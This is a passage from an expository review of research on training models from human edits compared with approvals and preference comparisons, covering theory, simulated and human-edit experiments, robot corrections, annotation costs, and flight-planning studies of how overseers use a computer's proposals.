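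With enough data, SFT brings the model about as close to the ideal as the edited texts are, which in this example could still leave it 35% away. In the first theorem, SFT's possible shortfall is proportional to (1 − γ) times the starting distance, and more data doesn't remove it. SFT works best when users' edits bring each draft close to the ideal or when the starting model is already close to it.

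DPO has no such floor. Under the balance equation, preference pairs made from edits follow the same kind of formula that reward models use, with the difference in expected edit cost replacing the difference in scores. By the second theorem, DPO can therefore get arbitrarily close to the ideal, even from partial edits. But the number of edits it needs depends on coverage, meaning how well the logged pairs represent the outputs a trained model might produce. A log of only short emails, for example, gives little guidance about long ones.

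Learning from cost doesn't need the balance equation. According to the third theorem, how much data it needs depends on how often the starting model already writes what the ideal model would, and on the complexity of the relationship between a draft and its cost. Misra and colleagues favour this method when SFT and DPO both face difficulties and the cost follows a simple rule, such as a weighted sum of a few features.

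A developer can also lower SFT's floor by deploying the retrained model, collecting edits to its new drafts, and training again. Apart from sampling error, each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − γ, so five rounds would reduce the 50% in the example to about 8%. Misra and colleagues proved a guarantee for this procedure when each round uses more edits than the last, about twice as many when γ is 0.3. Like coactive learning, the procedure relies on editors continuing to make partial improvements.

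### Strong and weak editors

Misra and colleagues adapted the two PRELUDE tasks, with four document sources for each. The agent was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and the editor was Qwen 3 32B. They logged edits to 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails twice, once with a strong editor and once with a weak one. The strong editor applied every part of the hidden preference to each draft. The weak editor applied only a random selection of the parts, so it might make a summary brief but not put it in the second person. They then tested each trained model on 200 requests, always with the strong editor, and repeated this three times.

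The experiments tested SFT, DPO and two combinations, but left out learning from cost because it was hard to implement. The table gives the mean edit cost as a share of the draft's length. This share can exceed 1 when the editor's version is longer than the draft.

| Method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
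| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensembling | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, SFT matched the first theorem's prediction. Training on the strong editor's work reduced editing by 43%, while training on the weak editor's work hardly reduced it. For emails, the choice of editor made little difference to SFT.

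The results for DPO are harder to reconcile with the theory. Its email scores were the same for both editors, as expected of a method that tolerates partial edits. But after training on the strong editor's summaries, it did worse than the untrained model. Models trained with DPO or the combined loss also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues cut the repetition from every method's output before scoring.

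With the weak editor's summaries, DPO appears to beat SFT (0.83 to 0.93), but the SFT figure varied widely between runs. When Llama 3.3 70B did the test edits instead, DPO and SFT scored 0.78 and 0.77, respectively. The evidence that DPO works better with partial edits therefore comes mostly from emails, where it also beat SFT with the strong editor.

The combined loss trains one model on both objectives by adding a weighted SFT term to the DPO term. It cut the editing of summaries by 78% with the strong editor and 62% with the weak one, far more than either method alone. The SFT term may have kept the model close to text that someone had written, which DPO alone doesn't ensure. But for emails with the weak editor, the combined loss barely reduced editing. Misra and colleagues suspect they chose the weight poorly, because they based it on how well the model predicted held-out edits rather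 than how much editing its drafts needed.

Late ensembling keeps the SFT, DPO and combined models separate and learns during use which one to rely on. It tries each model once. For every later request *t*, it picks the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α · √(log t / N)

where *N* is the number of times it has used that model and α sets how much it explores. The subtracted term is large for models it has rarely tried, so an unlucky start doesn't rule a model out for good.

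To compare robustness, Misra and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best one in the setting where that gap was largest. Late ensembling had the smallest gap, at 0.159, but the combined loss was almost the same, at 0.161. The averages in the table would give gaps of 0.08 and 0.15, so Misra and colleagues probably took the worst setting within each run before averaging. Late ensembling gives some protection to a developer who doesn't know how thorough the users will be, but if one model is best throughout, late ensembling does worse than that model alone because it also tries the others.

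None of these models learned from approvals and rejections alone, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the edits added. Comparing against a model that did would be fairly easy, because the simulated PRELUDE user described by Gao and colleagues already decides whether a draft is acceptable before rewriting it. A researcher could keep that decision, discard the rewrite, and train on the approved drafts or on a model that predicts approval. Late ensembling could also use approvals, since it needs only one number for each draft.

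The weak editor also simulates only a mild form of carelessness. It skips parts of the preference at random, so it still corrects every part in some drafts, and the log as a whole covers the full preference. A reviewer who never checks doses would leave a log with no dose corrections.

### Corrections compared with ratings

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, came closer to a direct comparison, but used simulated robots and cars instead of text. Of their ten tasks, six involved a jointed body learning to move, one a robot arm, and three highway traffic. For each feedback type, they trained reward models on 10,000 pieces of simulated feedback, then trained new agents on the scores from those models. Each task has a known true reward, so they could measure the agents' performance against it.

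They generated the feedback from that true reward and from expert agents they had trained. A segment is up to 50 consecutive steps of an agent's behaviour.

| Feedback | What the simulated overseer supplied | What noise did to it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment | Shifted the score |
| Comparison | The better of two segments | Swapped some labels, mostly in close pairs |
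| Correction | An expert's better attempt from the same starting point | Swapped some labels, so that the original counted as better |
| Demonstration | The expert's attempt, which the reward model compared with random behaviour | Shifted the recorded positions and actions |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar moments | Shifted the reward |
| Comparison of descriptions | The better of two such groups | Swapped some labels |

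Without noise, all six types of feedback could train competent agents on some tasks, and on three tasks agents trained with some types matched the experts. The two kinds of description generally did best, though demonstrations did better on the swimming task. Ordinary comparisons, the standard choice for language models, had no consistent advantage, but they still worked relatively well when the researchers supplied less feedback.

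Reward models trained on corrections agreed less with the true reward than those trained on ratings or comparisons. Metz and colleagues attribute this to corrections depending on what the experts happened to do, whereas the simulated ratings came straight from the true reward. This gave the simulated ratings an advantage that a human's ratings wouldn't have. The result also fits the theoretical finding that a correction gives little information about how good one starting point is compared with another.

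However, a reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of the final agent's performance. In the humanoid task, some reward models that matched the true reward badly still trained agents to nearly expert level. In a preliminary experiment on a single running task, corrections were again the weakest feedback type, this time measured by the agent's performance. Every pair of feedback types that excluded corrections outperformed each type alone.

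The noise levels ranged from 0.1 to 3. On the rating scale, a level of 0.5 means a typical error of about 5 points before the researchers clipped ratings to the 1-to-10 range. Descriptions were the most robust to noise, while ratings and comparisons lost much of their agreement with the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that it kept the reward model from putting too much weight on pairs that were almost equally good.

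The noise could make a correction count as worse than the original, but it never produced the half-finished corrections that anchoring causes. The ratings also differ from binary review, because a score with ten possible values can carry up to 3.3 bits, while an approval or rejection carries at most 1. Each type of feedback supplied the same number of responses, although a person could probably rate several segments in the time it takes to correct one.

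### Editors who know more than the model

In PRELUDE, the assistant could in principle make a habit of everything the editor wants. Real overseers also add facts. If someone on the shop's staff adds "as I promised on the phone" to an email, the phrase is true and useful to that customer, but a model trained to reproduce it may learn to mention phone calls that never happened.

In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 medical notes that a commercial product had drafted from recorded consultations and clinicians had then edited. They estimated that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs didn't support, perhaps because the clinician remembered an examination or had seen a new test result.

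The real notes are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues ran their training experiment on simulated edits. They used 5,821 hospital admissions from a public dataset, each with a summary written by a clinician. Three small open-weight models drafted summaries from the patient's earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the clinician's version, first in facts and then in style. This editor is more realistic than PRELUDE's in one respect, because its additions come from what a clinician recorded.

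SFT on the edited summaries made all three models cover more of what clinicians would include, but also made them less faithful to the patient's notes. For Qwen 2.5 7B, overlap with the medical terms in the clinician's summary rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while the accuracy score fell from 3.4 to 1.9 on a 1-to-5 scale. The model had learned to include certain kinds of detail, and it did so even when it didn't have the information.

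To fix this, Jeong and colleagues split each edit into separate changes and had GPT-5.5 check each change against the patient's notes. They undid the unsupported changes and trained on what remained. The resulting models kept much of the improvement in coverage and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries for ten patients. For eight patients, they judged the untrained model's summary better supported than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. For nine, they judged the summary from the model trained on filtered edits at least as well supported as the untrained model's.

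The filter makes mistakes. For one of the three models, it agreed with clinicians on 78% of the changes they checked. Jeong and colleagues tested only SFT, but DPO might not avoid the problem either, since the text with the unsupported fact is the one marked as better. A rejection can also depend on information the model doesn't have, but it doesn't give the model a sentence to copy. This is one way the extra detail in an edit can do harm that an approval or rejection would not.

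### How far simulated editors resemble people

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) uses a simplified version of PRELUDE with both kinds of editor. GPT-4o summarised short Wikipedia articles for a given audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers. One version of the assistant didn't learn from the edits, one had the five latest edits in its prompt, and one kept a running list of inferred preferences. This third version resembles CIPHER, but it doesn't look up similar documents, because each editor kept the same audience throughout.

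With GPT-4o as the editor, both learning methods beat the baseline after a single edit and then hardly improved. With human editors, showing the assistant past edits brought no measurable improvement between the first summary and the tenth. The running list did bring an improvement, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because the people in that group mostly deleted sentences, and slow loading may have driven the more careful participants away. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method helped the human editors.

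That conclusion may be too strong. Of the 64 people who finished, Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. That left 30, with 8 to 13 for each method, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. It gives better evidence about how human and simulated editors differ. Summaries for children averaged 88 tokens after people edited them and 157 after GPT-4o did. People often cut sentences without rewording anything, which suggests they settled for the first acceptable version. GPT-4o rewrote more, and more consistently, so its preferences were easier to infer. Experiments with simulated editors may therefore overstate how quickly a system would learn from people.

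The human participants also rated each draft's suitability from 0 to 100 before editing it. They tended to make fewer changes to drafts they rated higher, but the correlation was only −0.32, so the amount of editing accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings. Some people may have left a poor draft alone to save effort, and others may have polished one they already liked. Collecting a quick rating with each edit would help a developer recognize these cases.

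## Training experiments with edits made by people

Human editors cost far more than a language model simulating an editor, and they work less consistently, but they have knowledge and taste that nobody has written down as a preference. Several research groups have therefore paid for thousands of human edits and trained models on them. These models mostly do better than the models they are compared with, but the two usually differ in more than the kind of feedback.

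### Professional writers

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) argue in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* that preference pairs do little to teach a model to avoid clichés if both outputs are full of them. They paid 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to improve 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction, written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The writers could select any stretch of text, rewrite it, and label the fault with one of seven categories. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, needless explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%.

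Most of the edits were small. About three-quarters replaced one phrase with another of similar length, and 70% of the edits that weren't deletions kept the original meaning. A model trained on them will therefore learn mainly about style.

Even professionals disagreed about what needed changing. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. The passages they chose overlapped only moderately, so one writer leaving a sentence unedited is weak evidence that the sentence is good. As in Gröner and Chiou's study, the amount of editing was a poor guide to how much the editor liked the draft, with a correlation of −0.31.

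In a follow-up, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 drafts and their edited versions. From each pair, the models learned to pick the edited paragraph and to predict the scores from 1 to 10 that the writer had given the paragraph before and after editing. The researchers then tested the models on 4,729 judgments of writing quality from five datasets. The table gives the percentage of judgments each system matched; guessing would match 50%. Skywork is a general reward model trained on ordinary preference data, and Pangram is a commercial detector of AI-written text.

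| Judgments | Trained on writers' edits | Skywork | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, AI text against human text | 99.8 | 90.3 | 100.0 |
| Experts, long stories | 80.6 | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Experts, held-out drafts and edits | 72.6 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Experts, two human texts | 67.3 | 34.0 | 47.3 |
| Crowd votes, two AI texts | 51.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 60.5 | 65.0 |

Pangram's score suggests that a reward model could do well just by recognizing human writing, since every edit puts human words into an AI's paragraph. That can't fully explain the edit-trained model's results, because it also did fairly well on pairs of human texts, where Pangram performed at chance. But OpenAI's o1, which had no training on these edits, did slightly better on those pairs (68.7). On crowd votes, the edit-trained model did no better than chance. It had learned the preferences of trained writers,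 which the public doesn't necessarily share.

The 14-point lead over Skywork doesn't show that training on edits works better than training on comparisons, because Skywork's training data covered general requests, while the other model's came from experts in the skill being tested. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to have the same writers both edit paragraphs and choose between them, then train a model on each set.

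Chakrabarty and colleagues also used the edits to improve new text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find weak phrases and rewrite them as the writers had done. For each of 100 drafts, a fine-tuned model produced 20 revisions, and the reward model picked the best. Nine professional writers then ranked the chosen revision, a random revision and the original draft without knowing which was which. The chosen revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26. The random revision ranked only slightly better than the draft, even though the researchers had first discarded any revision that the reward model scored below the draft. Most of the gain therefore came from using the edits as preference pairs to choose among revisions, rather than from imitating the edits.

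### Correcting only the false parts

People can agree more easily on what a photograph shows than on the quality of writing, which depends on taste. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, studied a model that answers questions about images and often mentions things that aren't in them. Annotators corrected only the false segments of about 1,400 responses. The average response had 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Non-existent or wrongly identified objects were the most common fault (41%), followed by wrong positions (20%) and wrong numbers (17%).

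The argument for this method is that a correction changes little besides the quality people care about. Yu and colleagues divide the difference between two outputs into three parts: that quality, features that happen to go with it, and random variation in wording. Two independently written descriptions of a kitchen differ in all three. One may be more accurate, but it may also be longer and begin with a different object, and the model can't learn from the pair which of these made it better. If a person instead corrects "three cups" to "two cups" in a single description, the original and the corrected version differ only in accuracy.

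They also changed the training method so that it uses the location of the fault. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, and each token counts equally. Yu and colleagues give the corrected tokens a larger weight γ:

score = (1/N) · [Σ log p(unchanged tokens) + γ · Σ log p(corrected tokens)]

Here *N* is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, which stops long responses from gaining an advantage. If a response has 40 tokens and the annotator corrected 4, those 4 make up 10% of the total weight in ordinary DPO. With γ = 5, they make up 20 out of 56, or 36%. The extra weight recovers some of the information that a standard preference pair loses.

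On one test, 50.5% of the starting model's descriptions included a non-existent object, compared with 12.2% of the trained model's. The figure was 38.1% for LLaVA-RLHF, a competing model trained on about 10,000 ordinary comparisons. The improvement was smaller on a broader test, in which people marked false statements of every kind. At least one false statement was contained in 74.7% of the starting model's responses, 55.5% of the trained model's and 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's.

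Training on 1,400 corrections appears to have worked better than training on seven times as many comparisons. But LLaVA-RLHF started from a different model, and Yu and colleagues made two other changes that reduce false statements. They fine-tuned their model on human-labelled questions about images, and they stopped cropping the training images, because cropping can remove an object that the accompanying text describes. They report that the fine-tuning alone reduced false statements considerably, so the result wasn't due to the corrections alone.

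These corrections also avoid a problem that Jeong and colleagues found in clinicians' edits, where the editor added facts that the model could not have obtained from its input. The annotator uses the same picture that the model receives, so every corrected fact can be checked against it.

### Edits on top of comparisons

Developers of large models have tended to use edits alongside comparisons rather than in place of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of open-weight models, describes annotators who compared two responses to each request, saying which was better and by how much. They could then improve the better response by editing it directly or by giving the model feedback and letting it try again. For part of the data, Meta therefore had three responses, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected.

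One such ranking contains three preference pairs. The comparison of chosen and rejected responses shows which of the model's existing behaviors to encourage, and the edited response shows that even the better one could improve. Meta trained its reward model on all these rankings, then used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 new outputs for each request. It used the selected outputs for SFT, so an edit could influence many responses that no annotator had edited. The account of this process doesn't separate the effect of the edits from that of the comparisons.

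Meta's version of DPO also included an SFT term with a weight of 0.2, which kept the preferred responses from becoming less probable during training. The combined loss that Misra and colleagues later tested on simulated edits uses the same principle.

For conversations in which the model used tools such as a search engine, Meta had annotators compare two possible messages at each step and edit one only if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message, so an early mistake didn't spoil the rest of the example. Meta had first trained the model on machine-generated examples of tool use, which left the annotators with less to fix.

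The Chinese developer Baichuan followed a similar rule. According to the *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), annotators ranked several responses and had to modify the best one if it fell short of the company's standards. This limits editing, which takes more work than ranking, to cases where the model can't produce a good answer and ranking would only identify the least bad response.

### One group comments and another edits

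NVIDIA, the chip company, collected a much larger set of edits and divided the work differently. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries and regions. The requests came from real users of chatbots and covered general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. A variety of models wrote the responses, and the work then went through four stages:

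1. Three to five annotators each wrote 2 to 10 sentences about how helpful a response was. They began with a verdict on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful".
2. The researchers kept the three comments whose verdicts agreed most, because the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken.
3. They set aside responses that most annotators called perfect, which left nothing to improve, or not helpful at all, which would have needed complete rewriting.
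4. Other annotators edited the remaining responses to carry out the comments, and summarised what they had changed.

The vendors required relevant qualifications for science and programming tasks and banned the use of language models. Afterwards, a language model compared each editor's summary with the comments, and the researchers removed any comment that the editor had apparently ignored. This left comments on 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461.

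Early on, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing. The researchers inspected the disagreements and found that the commenters were right much more often. They attribute this to incentives, since an editor who acknowledges a serious fault has to repair it, while a commenter only has to mention it. The bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, and the good ones lengthened them by 33, probably because deleting is less work than writing. Overseers who have to fix the faults they find may also find fewer of them, for the same reason.

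The researchers had this work redone, but kept 3,274 of the bad edits as examples of what not to do. A model trained to edit with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults. Human editors keep most of the original words, so a model that copies the response already gets most of the tokens right. The researchers then trained a reward model to prefer good edits to both bad edits and plain copies, and used it for reinforcement learning, after which the editing model stopped copying.

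The finished system uses three models to answer a request. The first writes a draft. The second, trained on the annotators' comments, writes ten comments on the draft, and the system discards any that call the draft perfect. The third, trained on the edits, revises the draft using up to three of the remaining comments.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests for which a language model judges the answers. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the drafts, revision raised the score from 62.4 to 74.8. With a stronger model, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, the score rose only from 85.0 to 87.0. They then replaced parts of the system to find out which mattered. The table gives the results for the stronger model, with tests in order of difficulty.

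| How the system revised the draft | AlpacaEval (easy) | MT Bench (medium) | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| Nemotron comments on its own draft and edits it | 64.6 | 9.11 | 84.6 |
| Trained commenter, Nemotron edits | 66.2 | 8.94 | 85.4 |
| Trained editor, no comments | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
| Trained commenter, editor trained with SFT only | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |
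| Full system | 62.8 | 9.16 | 87.0 |

The third row is the best test of the human edits. Nemotron received the same kind of comments as the full system but had not been trained on the dataset's edits, and it came within 1.6 points of the full system on Arena Hard. The margin of error on each score is about 1.5 points, so the difference could be chance. Nemotron did better than the trained editor on the easy requests and worse on MT Bench. Removing the comments from an SFT-trained editor lowered its Arena Hard score by 1.9 points, to slightly below that of the unrevised drafts. The comments therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the edits on hard requests, but the trained editor did better without them on easy ones.

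The system's advantage became clearer when it could generate more text. With eight drafts and about 16 useful comments on each, it scored 91.0 on Arena Hard. Generating 16 drafts and picking the best, which took a similar amount of computation, scored 88.5. A better model for choosing the final answer raised the system's score to 92.7, just above the 92.3 of DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model in March 2025. A small check with human judges was less conclusive. They preferred the revised answer for 16 requests and the original for 7, and saw no difference for 21. If neither were better, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

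Wang and colleagues also trained the model that writes the drafts itself, using supervised fine-tuning on the system's best answers. Nemotron's Arena Hard score without any revision then rose from 85.0 to 88.4. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but it was learning from a stronger model's drafts, so the edits explain only part of that increase.

NVIDIA also collected ordinary comparisons of the same responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe 40,476 of them in *HelpSteer3-Preference* and use them to train reward models. The best of these models beat earlier ones by about ten percentage points on two standard tests. Although the comparisons and edits cover the same responses, their results don't show which kind of feedback works better, because the comparisons were used to train models that judge responses and the edits to train a model that rewrites them.

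### Correcting a robot's movements

A robot's proposal is a movement, which an overseer can correct by taking hold of the arm. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, applied coactive learning to two robots with jointed arms, PR2, which did household chores, and Baxter, which moved groceries at a checkout. The robots had to learn preferences such as keeping a knife away from people and not carrying water over a laptop.

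Their algorithm, the trajectory preference perceptron, generates many paths for the arm, scores each one as a weighted sum of features, and proposes the one with the highest score. After the user supplies a somewhat better path, the algorithm updates its weights the way Shivaswamy and Joachims's preference perceptron does.

The choice of features determines which other situations a correction affects. The robot describes objects by properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, liquid or electronic, and keeps separate weights for each pair of properties. If a user moves a bowl of water away from a laptop, the robot updates its weights for liquids near electronic devices, which also changes how it carries a cup past a phone. Other features describe how far the object tilts, how smoothly it moves and how the arm bends.

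Users could respond in two main ways. They could watch the robot's top-ranked paths in a simulator and click on one that was better than the top one, which amounts to a comparison. Or they could correct one point on the path. Baxter's arm becomes almost weightless when someone holds its wrist, so users could move it to the right place by hand. PR2 users dragged the point on a screen instead.

Jain and colleagues had experts rate 3,400 paths from 1 to 5 and measured how well each algorithm ranked them. In the table, a score of 1 means that the robot's first choice always had the highest rating available, and 0.5 means that its rating was half as high. The scores are averages over the first 20 rounds of feedback, with no earlier training.

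| Method | Baxter, groceries | PR2, household |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids collisions only | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Follows preferences that programmers wrote by hand | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Treats each corrected path as the best possible | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Trajectory preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The last two methods used the same kind of feedback but interpreted it differently. A user who moves the arm partway out of danger hasn't shown the ideal path, and a robot that treats her correction as ideal will collect contradictory examples. SFT on half-finished edits carries the same risk.

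In a user study, five students trained Baxter on ten tasks each until they were satisfied with its first choice. Each task took an average of about three clicks and two corrections by hand, and 5.5 minutes in all. After about five responses, the robot outperformed a system trained on the experts' ratings that couldn't learn from the new user. The students corrected the arm by hand more often on the harder tasks. Jain and colleagues recommend such corrections when all the top-ranked paths are bad, or when the best one has only a small flaw. Meta's annotators followed a similar rule, editing a message only if both options had failed.

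Jain's users gave feedback before the robot carried out the task. In a 2017 system by Bajcsy and colleagues, the person pushes the robot's arm while it is moving. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, explain that this system treats the push as evidence about what the person wants, and that its Bayesian reasoning leads to an update much like that of coactive learning. The robot can therefore change its behaviour during the task instead of waiting for the next attempt.

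A correction can also replace the robot's action. In the older method DAgger, an expert supplies the right action for every situation the robot gets into, and the robot retrains on the growing set of examples. This works well if the expert is always right and willing to label every step. Schmittle and colleagues tested a less demanding method on a simulated car driving through houses, with programmed teachers that intervened only when the car's choice was bad enough. The teacher gave one of three kinds of feedback: the exact action it wanted, a choice between two actions, or a rough instruction such as "avoid doors".

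All three kinds brought the car close to the teacher's ideal in only one house. They left it far from the ideal in the other two because the teacher stopped correcting once the errors fell below its threshold for intervening.

### What an edit costs

The case for edits depends on their price as well as their content. The best figures come from Chakrabarty and colleagues' two studies of professional writers. In the first, the researchers paid $100 for editing 25 paragraphs, which typically took three hours. That is $4 and about seven minutes per paragraph, or roughly 50 cents and one minute per edit. In the second, they paid $100 for ranking ten sets of three texts, or $10 per set.

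A ranking of three texts contains three preference pairs. At these rates, $1,000 would buy 250 edited paragraphs, which give 250 pairs, or 100 rankings, which give 300 pairs. Edits from experts therefore needn't cost much more per pair than comparisons from experts. The 250 edited paragraphs also serve as finished texts for SFT, and the edits mark about 1,900 faults. The rates are only a rough guide, since researchers set them for different tasks at different times. But careful reading takes much of an expert's time in either case, and fixing a paragraph after that may not take much longer.

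An untrained visitor to a chatbot site can compare two answers and vote for one in seconds, and a developer can collect huge numbers of these comparisons. If RLHF-V's advantage over LLaVA-RLHF came entirely from the kind of feedback, 1,400 corrections were worth at least 10,000 comparisons. Corrections would then be better value if each cost less than about seven times as much as a comparison. The two models also differed in other ways, so the true break-even point is uncertain and probably lower.

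Quality control can make edits more expensive to collect, as it did for NVIDIA's data. For a comparison, three to five people each made a choice and justified it in 10 to 50 words. For an edit, three to five people each wrote a comment of 50 to 250 words, and then someone else revised the response and summarised the changes. An edit collected this way must cost several times as much as a comparison, and the ablations give only weak evidence that the revision itself was worth paying for.

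A fair test would divide one budget equally among edits, comparisons and written comments from the same annotators, and train the same model on each. Comments take less effort than edits, and the HelpSteer3 commenters were also franker about serious faults, but someone or something still has to carry the comments out. Nemotron could do this nearly as well as a model trained on thousands of human edits, though it sometimes added its own remarks or offered several versions. As models get better at following instructions, a human rewrite should add less when the overseer can say what is wrong. It should keep more of its value when she can't, as when a writer hears that a sentence is clumsy but can only show why by writing another.

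## Experiments in which overseers could change a plan or an action

An edit can stop a mistake before it takes effect, so it can be worth making even if no model learns from it. The cleanest test of this would give everyone the same proposals, let half the people only approve or reject them, and let the other half edit them. Several experiments come close, but they instead compare people who receive a computer's plan with people who start without one, or people who can edit with people who have no say. They still show what overseers do when they can change a plan, which includes spoiling plans that were already right.

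### Pilots planning around storms

Airline pilots often have to change route in mid-flight to avoid bad weather. The best new route depends on wind, fuel and turbulence, and on how far the pilot trusts the forecast. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested three versions of a program that helps with this task. Their 30 pilots came from eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying behind them. Ten pilots, assigned at random, used each version:

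- **Sketching.** The pilot draws a route by clicking on navigation points, and the program works out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes.
- **Constraints.** The pilot can also set the most turbulence and rain he will accept, and the program finds the shortest route within those limits. This resembles narrowing, except that the pilot sets the limit before there is a proposal.
- **Automatic.** The program also suggests a route of its own as soon as it detects a problem, looking for one with no turbulence and no rain.

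Under the instructions for the automatic version, every pilot in the experiment could accept the computer's suggested route, keep the original one or develop his own. All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order.

| Case | What the table counts | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A storm that the flight can pass to the north | Pilots who took the computer's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
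| 2. A storm with headwinds on its southern side | Pilots who took the slower southern route | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 3. Scattered storms, with a poor suggestion from the computer | Pilots who took the poor route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4. A single storm drifting north-east | Pilots who took the faster northern route | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Case 2 shows the benefit of a computer's proposal. The program took the wind into account every time, but three of the pilots who sketched their own routes never opened the wind map, which would have shown them that the southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer.

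In Case 3, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program was wrong. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms, although storms in Texas are volatile and the gap could have closed. A western route was clearly better, and the program would have suggested one if the pilot had allowed light turbulence and rain.

The difference between four and one in Case 3 is weak evidence because each version had only ten pilots. If the version made no difference, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would occur by chance about three times in ten. The results for Cases 1 and 2 are statistically stronger, but the computer's suggestion was good in those cases.

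### Why pilots accepted the poor route

Layton and colleagues asked the pilots to think aloud, and the recordings suggest that those in Case 3 didn't simply trust the computer without checking. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version, which showed them a suggestion, worked out detailed routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who only sketched and three of those who used constraints.

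The pilots went wrong in how they compared the routes. Several of them drew the western route, noticed moderate turbulence in its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's eastern route without considering whether the storms on either side of it might move. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. This partly resembles anchoring, since they started with the computer's route, but they did consider another and returned to the first because it was the only option left.

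Case 1 suggests a second reason. A pilot who sketched his own route had to choose it one leg at a time. North of the storm, he had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or carry on for another leg. He zoomed in and saw that the early turn passed close to the storm's forecast position, which made him wonder whether the forecast might be inaccurate. Six of the ten pilots who sketched a route chose one that stayed further from the storm. Most pilots who received a finished route looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine.

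Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. In their account, the program's design determined which decisions a pilot had to make, those decisions determined which part of the map he looked at, and what he saw there determined whether he thought about uncertainty. This is evidence against the idea that the option to edit will by itself make people check. The pilots with the automatic version had that option and used it, but they examined the routes they drew more critically than the one they were given.

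Leaving all the planning to people doesn't prevent poor choices either. One sketcher in Case 3 arrived at the same poor eastern route without any help from the computer, because he picked each navigation point in turn and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. Another went round the eastern edge of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues suggest that the program should offer the best route on each side of the storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. They warn that he may then fixate on those two and overlook a better third. An overseer using this design would compare the two routes and sketch another if both were bad.

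Case 4 had no single right answer. The southern route cost about 2% more fuel and took three extra minutes but kept well clear of a storm moving north, and a third of the pilots thought this was worth it. Layton and colleagues conclude that people need a way to create their own alternatives even when the computer offers good ones. This is a reason to allow editing even when there are no errors to catch, since a reasonable pilot may turn down a good route because he weighs fuel against safety differently from the program.

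In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, to study when a computer's suggestions help their planning and when they harm it. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) describe keeping a person "in the loop" as the typical safeguard for situations the software's designers didn't foresee. All 30 pilots in Case 3 were in the loop, but eight of them chose the route between the thunderstorms.

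### Editing an assistant's plan

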